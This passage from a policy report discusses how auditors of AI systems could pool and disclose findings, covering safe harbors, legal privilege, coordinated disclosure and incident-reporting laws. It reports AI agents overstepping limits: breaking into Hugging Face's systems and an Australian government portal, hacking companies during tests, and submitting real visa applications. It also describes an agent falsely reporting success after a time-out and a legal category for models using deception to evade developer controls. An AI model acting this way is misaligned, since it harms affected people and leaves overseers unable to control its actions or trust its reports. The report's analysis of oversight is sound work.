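The evidence on whether the act worked is mixed. In 2019, the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent harm, but nobody has reliably measured how much harm the act prevented. The national database that was supposed to combine the organizations' reports opened only in 2019, 14 years after the act passed. In 2025, the inspector general reported that hospitals had failed to capture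 about half of the harm to a sample of Medicare patients in 2018. A privilege can make people less afraid to report failures, but they still have to notice them and take the time to write them up.

The hospital group in the example might be able to use this act today. If it treated the chatbot's failure as a danger to patients, it could report the failure to its own safety organization, perhaps with B's help. The insurer and the model's developer couldn't, because they don't provide health care. A safety organization could therefore notice that several hospitals had the same problem, but it would probably miss a pattern that extended beyond medicine.

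### Safe harbors for evaluators

Researchers have asked for legal protection for AI evaluators since at least 2024, mostly to cover testing rather than the sharing of evidence between auditors. They worried that outsiders who tested a public model for dangerous behavior would break its terms of service, lose their accounts or get sued. At a workshop in October 2024, many speakers supported legal protections for this testing, known as safe harbors, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law of security research, said that existing protections cover security testing and should explicitly extend to testing for problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

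Auditor B, by contrast, already has permission to test the chatbot because the hospital group invited it in. It still needs permission to tell someone else what it found.

The January 2026 paper on frontier auditing comes closer. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer could sue an auditor over an honest finding that hurt its sales or share price. Auditors have much less money than the companies they examine, so they might turn down the riskiest models, where an outside check is most useful. The paper recommends a safe harbor that would:

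- protect good-faith testing under rules that the auditor has disclosed
- require responsible disclosure and forbid auditors to misuse sensitive information or take it away without authorization
- cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits
- depend on auditors showing that they met the conditions, after the fact if there is a dispute.

This version would protect B's audit better than it would protect B's report to the hub. The hospital group could argue that sending its information to a hub was misuse that the conditions forbid. A legislature could fix this by stating that a report to an approved hub counts as responsible disclosure if it leaves out specified secrets.

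The law would also have to override the contract, which CISA 2015 avoids doing. Congress has overridden contracts in other areas. For example, the Speak Out Act of 2022 stops courts from enforcing nondisclosure agreements signed before a sexual harassment or assault dispute arose. A similar law for AI could make an agreement unenforceable to the extent that it stopped an auditor from reporting certain anomalies to the hub. Developers would object strongly, and some might respond by giving auditors less access. It would be wise to limit the override to dangerous anomalies and leave the rest to negotiation.

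Developers can protect auditors even without a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers make similar promises in their contracts and commit not to retaliate.

Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would protect employees and contractors who report real or suspected violations. The bill would also require large developers to hire government-licensed verification organizations, and an auditor might count as a contractor. But the chatbot's failure may not violate anything, and protection for reporting violations doesn't obviously cover telling a rival's auditor about a bug.

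### The White House's November proposal

In mid-November 2026, President Trump's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. The task force doesn't appear to have published the text, and accounts differ on which companies it meant.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, of a proposal for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to those that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) similarly describes an effort to get critical infrastructure providers to share details of attacks without fear of legal consequences.

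By contrast, LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose own models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent, also describes the proposal as applying to AI companies that report critical incidents. A developer whose model hacked someone may be at fault, unlike a bank that reports being hacked.

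None of these accounts mentions auditors, and even the broadest version would do little to protect them directly. An agency that decides not to fine a company still can't stop a client from suing its auditor or a patient from suing a hospital. The proposal also concerns security incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover the chatbot. It might help auditors indirectly, since a client with less to fear from regulators has less reason to keep its auditor quiet.

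The proposal isn't binding either, and the administration's position has changed quickly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force told developers in early October that they must disclose incidents immediately. Later that month, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. If a company reported an incident in reliance on November's approach, that approach could change before an agency reviewed the case.

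Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the same task force and the leading AI companies agreed on December 3 that the companies should hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. As a result, more auditors will soon know about failures that they have no clear legal right to compare with one another.

### Could protection do more harm than good?

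Critics reasonably object that immunity and privilege could hurt victims. Under a privilege like the one hospitals have, the patient could still get the chatbot's logs and probably B's original audit report, but not the hub's finding that eleven other companies had the same failure. That finding might be her best evidence that the model or a shared library was defective.

Supporters of the privilege can reply that the finding might not exist without it, because no client would have let its auditor report. The strength of this reply depends on how many more reports a privilege would bring in, and the hospital evidence doesn't settle that. A narrower privilege would avoid much of the conflict. The law could protect individual reports and clients' identities, but require the hub to publish its general findings after companies have had time to fix the problem. The patient could then learn that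 the failure was common and ask the developer for its records.

Another approach is to compensate victims without making them prove fault, as the US has done since 1988 for people injured by certain vaccines. MLex's *Report compares approaches for US AI agent policy* (2025) summarizes a report in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compares no-fault compensation with ordinary lawsuits and with immunity in exchange for safety measures. Compensation would help the patient even if she never saw the hub's files. But someone would have to fund it and decide which AI failures qualified.

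Protection could also shelter careless auditors. If B ran the time-out test twice, saw no failure and assured the hospital group that its chatbot was reliable, broad immunity might leave the patient with nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues call this a "liability gap" and say that a safe harbor must avoid it. The obvious way is to protect the act of sharing but not the quality of the audit, so that B could still be sued for testing badly but not for reporting a failure to the hub. Brundage and colleagues are just as wary of giving developers "something for nothing" by offering them broad protection in return for a shallow audit.

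If protection depends on B proving in court that it acted in good faith and followed best practices, B might win the case and still be bankrupted by legal fees. CISA 2015 requires courts to dismiss protected cases promptly, and an AI law would need a similar rule. For example, it could presume good faith when an auditor had used the hub's standard form and notified its client.

The last objection is that companies might report a failure, receive legal protection and never fix it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules don't reliably lead to independent investigations or to safety improvements across the industry. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules didn't require an independent investigation.

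An AI regulator could borrow a policy from environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of the fine for a company that finds its own violation, but the company normally has to disclose it within 21 days, correct it within 60 and take steps to prevent a repeat. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The AI regulator could set shorter deadlines for dangerous failures. These conditions should apply to the client, not the auditor, since B can't repair the hospital group's chatbot.

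It is also unclear how much fear of legal action reduces reporting. Geiger told the 2024 workshop that examples of research that legal risk had held back would help make the case for protection. For auditors, the wording of OpenAI's agreements is better evidence than a survey would be, because the agreements forbid most sharing outright.

### B's report under each protection

The table returns to B's report about the chatbot. It assumes that the hospital group didn't consent, except in the last two rows.

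| Protection | Could the hospital group sue B for reporting? | Could the patient's lawyer get the report from the hub? | Could a regulator fine the hospital group for the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| CISA 2015 | Yes, because the failure isn't a cyber threat | Probably | Yes |
| Safe harbor as Brundage and colleagues describe it | Perhaps, unless it covers reports to a hub | Probably | Yes |
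| The November proposal | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless agencies apply it beyond cybersecurity |
| Patient safety act, with the hospital group reporting to a listed organization | No, if B stays within what the hospital group authorized | Probably not | Yes, from other evidence |
| A contract clause that permits the report | No, if B follows the clause | Probably | Yes |

The contract clause gives B the most protection, and it is available now. A new law would add the most protection by making the hub's copy privileged, because a contract between B and the hospital group cannot bind the patient or a court.

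Until such a law exists, the hub can protect clients by keeping less information, as NASA does with pilots' reports. It could delete clients' names on a fixed schedule once it had finished matching reports, so that the names could no longer be subpoenaed. It would have to stop deleting relevant records as soon as it expected a lawsuit, because courts punish people who destroy evidence. Deleting names would also make it harder to ask auditors follow-up questions. That drawback is probably acceptable for an ordinary failure like the chatbot's, but the hub may need to know whom to contact about a dangerous one.

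## Who should act once a pattern is confirmed?

Once auditors confirm that several companies' models share a failure, the hub should tell everyone who can fix it, set a deadline, check the fixes and publish what users need to know. The hub should settle these steps in advance, because people can know about a danger for years without removing it, as they did before the 2025 midair collision near Washington. Little public evidence shows that AI developers act on what outside evaluators find, and current government reporting rules do not cover most of those findings.

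### From a match to a warning

Suppose the auditors of the hospital group and the insurer have both reported that an agent claims success after a tool times out. Before telling anyone else, the hub has to rule out a faulty test. Its analysts rerun both auditors' scripts, then write a new test with a different grader. An auditor who wasn't involved in either report repeats the work, because analysts who have announced a match may be slow to see that they were wrong.

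The analysts also learn whom to tell by swapping the model and the software library. If one model fails whichever library it runs with, the hub should tell that model's developer. If different models fail only with one library, the hub should tell its maintainers, then the companies that use it. If models from many developers fail with any library, the likely cause is how the industry trains them, and every leading developer needs to know.

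The contract clause drafted earlier lets the hub show reports only to auditors, so it would prevent the hub from telling anyone else who could fix the problem. The clause needs another sentence: "The Hub may tell anyone who can fix an Anomaly what it is and how to reproduce it, and may later publish a general description, but may not reveal which Client or Auditor found it."

The hub shouldn't send the test script to every developer at once, since each could run it on its rivals' public models. The hub could instead test the public models itself and tell each developer only its own result. Developers' own auditors could test the unreleased models.

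The deadline should depend on the fix. A maintainer might need a week to fix a bug that drops an error message. A developer can add an instruction to its model in a day, but may need months to train the behavior out. The hub could allow 45 days for a first safeguard and agree on a later date for the lasting repair.

Users can often act before the fault is traced or fixed. Hospital staff, for example, can check the booking system without knowing which library is at fault, so the hub could quickly advise companies to confirm that what their agents report really happened. After the deadline, it could publish the affected versions, the fix and, where safe, the test.

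### Telling many companies at once

Coordinated disclosure means telling the makers of affected systems about a flaw, and giving them time to fix it, before telling the public. With one maker, this mostly involves agreeing on a publication date, but with dozens, all of them have to keep the flaw secret until the slowest have fixed it.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a security researcher at KU Leuven, found that an attacker within range of a Wi-Fi network could make a device reuse an encryption key and then read some of its traffic. The attack became known as KRACK.

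| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 14 | Vanhoef tells the makers of the products he has tested |
| August 28 | The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University warns makers more widely |
| August 30 | OpenBSD, a free operating system, releases a fix without explaining it |
| October 10 | Microsoft fixes Windows, also without explaining it |
| October 16 | Vanhoef publishes the attack |
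| October 31 | Apple fixes iPhones |
| November 6 | Google releases a fix for Android |

Vanhoef wasn't sure at first whether he had found a set of separate bugs or a flaw in the Wi-Fi standard itself. Talking to the makers convinced him that the flaw was in the standard, and he then asked the center for help. An AI auditor with one client has no other developers to consult in this way.

OpenBSD didn't want to delay a finished fix, so Vanhoef let it release the fix early. He later called this a bad decision, because others could have found the flaw by studying the change. A hub would run the same risk if it let an open-source library release a fix early, because anyone can read the library's code.

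The makers had about three months from Vanhoef's first messages but only seven weeks from the wider warning, and some still weren't ready. The center normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact a maker, whether or not a fix exists. That puts pressure on slow companies, but it also puts their customers at some risk.

KRACK also had a small, clear remedy: stop devices from reinstalling a key they were already using. A behavior that models learn in training may have no such fix. Secrecy makes sense when publication would help an attacker, but an attacker would gain nothing from learning that a hospital's chatbot forgets bookings. For failures like that, a long delay would mainly protect the developer's reputation, so the hub should publish sooner.

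### The 2025 proposal

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a plan by Shayne Longpre and colleagues to bring this kind of disclosure to AI. According to Longpre, people who found a flaw at the time either emailed the developer and heard nothing more or complained on social media, and neither ensured a fix.

The plan includes a standard report form, with enough detail for developers to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency, and rules of conduct for people who look for flaws. It asks companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. Co-author Ruth Appel pointed out that flaws are often "transferable" between models.

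Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI now provides the form. In April 2025 the team was discussing a pilot of the center with possible partners, but no such center appears to have opened. Security experts at Carnegie Mellon do part of the center's job for security weaknesses.

Longpre and colleagues had in mind outsiders who are free to discuss what they find. Auditors would need a confidential way to report to the center, which would have to leave their clients out of its public record. But the hub should copy the idea of publishing developers' responses.

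### When a developer denies it or does nothing

A developer might reply that the test is unrealistic, or say that it can't reproduce the failure. The hub could then hand over the records of its own runs and offer to repeat them with an expert whom both sides accept. If the two sides still disagree, the hub could publish the result together with the developer's reply. If the developer doesn't answer by the deadline, the hub could publish anyway and, if people are in danger, tell a regulator. A private hub can't do much more, because it can't force anyone to change a model.

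The best evidence on how developers respond to third-party findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dated March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could matter under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a model change or new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

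Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that the study counted as having no response, since it would miss problems that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The sample also contained no private findings, which would make up most of a pool. Still, outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, and that includes auditors at other companies who want to know what worked. The hub could provide this information by retesting each model and listing the failure as fixed, disputed or unanswered.

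Developers have also been slow to report their own models' misbehavior. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI has since apologized to Australia, and in September published a framework for reporting misalignment along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

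*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. This is encouraging for a pool, because it suggests that not knowing what to look for was a large part of the problem. But the break-in was front-page news, and a confidential notice about missed appointments may not get the same attention.

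### When an auditor knows what its client doesn't

Suppose Auditor D is examining a bank whose AI agent pays customers' bills. D learns from a confidential report in the pool that the library drops time-out messages. The bank uses this library and doesn't know about the fault. D owes the bank a competent audit, but it has promised to keep the report secret.

D could ask the hospital group and the insurer, through the hub, for permission to tell the bank everything. But they may refuse or take weeks to answer, and the request itself would suggest that one of D's clients has the fault. D could instead ask the bank for permission to add a test whose purpose D can't explain. The bank would reasonably find this odd, and if it refuses, D will know about the danger but be unable to warn the bank.

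Running a new test is usually better. If D tests for time-outs in every engagement, doing so at the bank reveals nothing about anyone else. If the agent fails, the finding comes from the bank's own audit, so D can discuss it freely with the bank. The draft clause allows such a test because it lets auditors use the pool's reports to find anomalies. Terms like OpenAI's, read strictly, would not allow it unless the company where the finding originated had agreed. A test can also miss a rare failure, leaving D with a clean result that it has good reason to distrust.

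The hub could also send the warning itself, on the same day, to every company known to use the library. Nobody could then tell whose audit had uncovered the fault, and D wouldn't have to choose between two promises. However, the hub can only warn the bank if it knows what software the bank uses, which D may not reveal without the bank's consent. D would also have to stay silent until the warning went out, even though the bank relies on D to find such faults.

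Courts may not excuse an auditor whose duties to two clients conflict. In *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005), an English law firm acted for both sides of a property deal and didn't tell one client that the other had been convicted of fraud. The House of Lords held the firm liable to the uninformed client. Its duty to the other client was no excuse, because the firm had created the conflict itself. Auditors don't necessarily owe their clients as much as lawyers do, but D would be wise not to rely on that difference.

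D should therefore state in its contract from the start that it belongs to a pool, may learn things there that it can't pass on, and will run the pool's common tests. D should run the test first and ask the hub to send a warning if the result is doubtful or the bank refuses. Until then, it shouldn't issue a report calling the payment agent reliable. The pool also needs an emergency exception to its confidentiality rules. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers break a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and auditors should be able to do the same.

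### Could a government do the pooling?

A government can require developers to report, which no private hub can do. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and the US federal government began setting up a process in October 2026. All of these measures mainly cover incidents, whereas auditors try to find faults before an incident happens.

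SB 53 applies to four kinds of "critical safety incident", which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to injury, death or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
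- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last kind doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out, so the law leaves out much of what an auditor like Apollo Research looks for. An auditor may report through the channel for members of the public, but the California Legislature requires the state to review only developers' reports. LawAI adds that evaluators get no protection from retaliation.

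Fischer and Presta write that the threshold is so high that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met it. Laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027 set a 72-hour deadline but use essentially the same definition. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

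The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than California's list but still requires harm. It's unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the AI Office about Hugging Face, but the office judged OpenAI's notice insufficient and opened an investigation.

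Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve them. They must also monitor research papers and incident databases for signs of problems, and give third parties a clear way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If a hub published its findings, these developers should therefore monitor those too.

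The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. The EU has postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* says the draft guidance on that duty assumes single failures with simple causes. If so, the guidance would be a poor fit for recurring anomalies.

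The US federal process is the least settled. In early October, President Trump's AI task force called reporting an obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At a meeting on October 15, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, will build the reporting system, and that members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

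Voluntary guidance from three federal agencies is more useful to auditors. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the guidance also covers near misses. It would probably include the case of the Anthropic test model that submitted 20 visa applications on a real government website after the practice version failed to load. The time-out failure probably wouldn't qualify, because the agent gives a false report without breaking any limit.

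| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | US federal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI companies, according to the task force, but no statute requires it |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | "Immediately" |
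| May auditors report? | Yes, as members of the public | Yes, to developers that signed the code | No published rule |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law; officials may pass reports to other agencies | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Not yet settled |
| Anonymized public summary | Yearly, from January 2027 | Not required | None announced |

In all three, information mostly flows from developers to officials. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as one-way and information sharing as a continuing exchange. A pool needs the exchange because Auditor B has to learn what Auditor A found. GovAI recommends moving government systems toward such an exchange by covering near misses and incidents during testing, requiring developers to plan and complete fixes, and making sure lessons reach the whole industry.

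The two kinds of system can also interfere with each other. The Forum warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a notice from the hub could start it. That is reasonable if the incident is serious, but developers might avoid the hub if they feared every notice would lead to a legal dispute. Limiting liability for those who report would reduce that fear.

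Since clients would share less with a regulator that could fine them, governments could do more good by paying for the pool and having someone else run it, as the regulator does in aviation. They could then require developers to answer the hub's notices by a deadline and say what they had changed. A developer could still disagree with a finding but could not legally ignore it.
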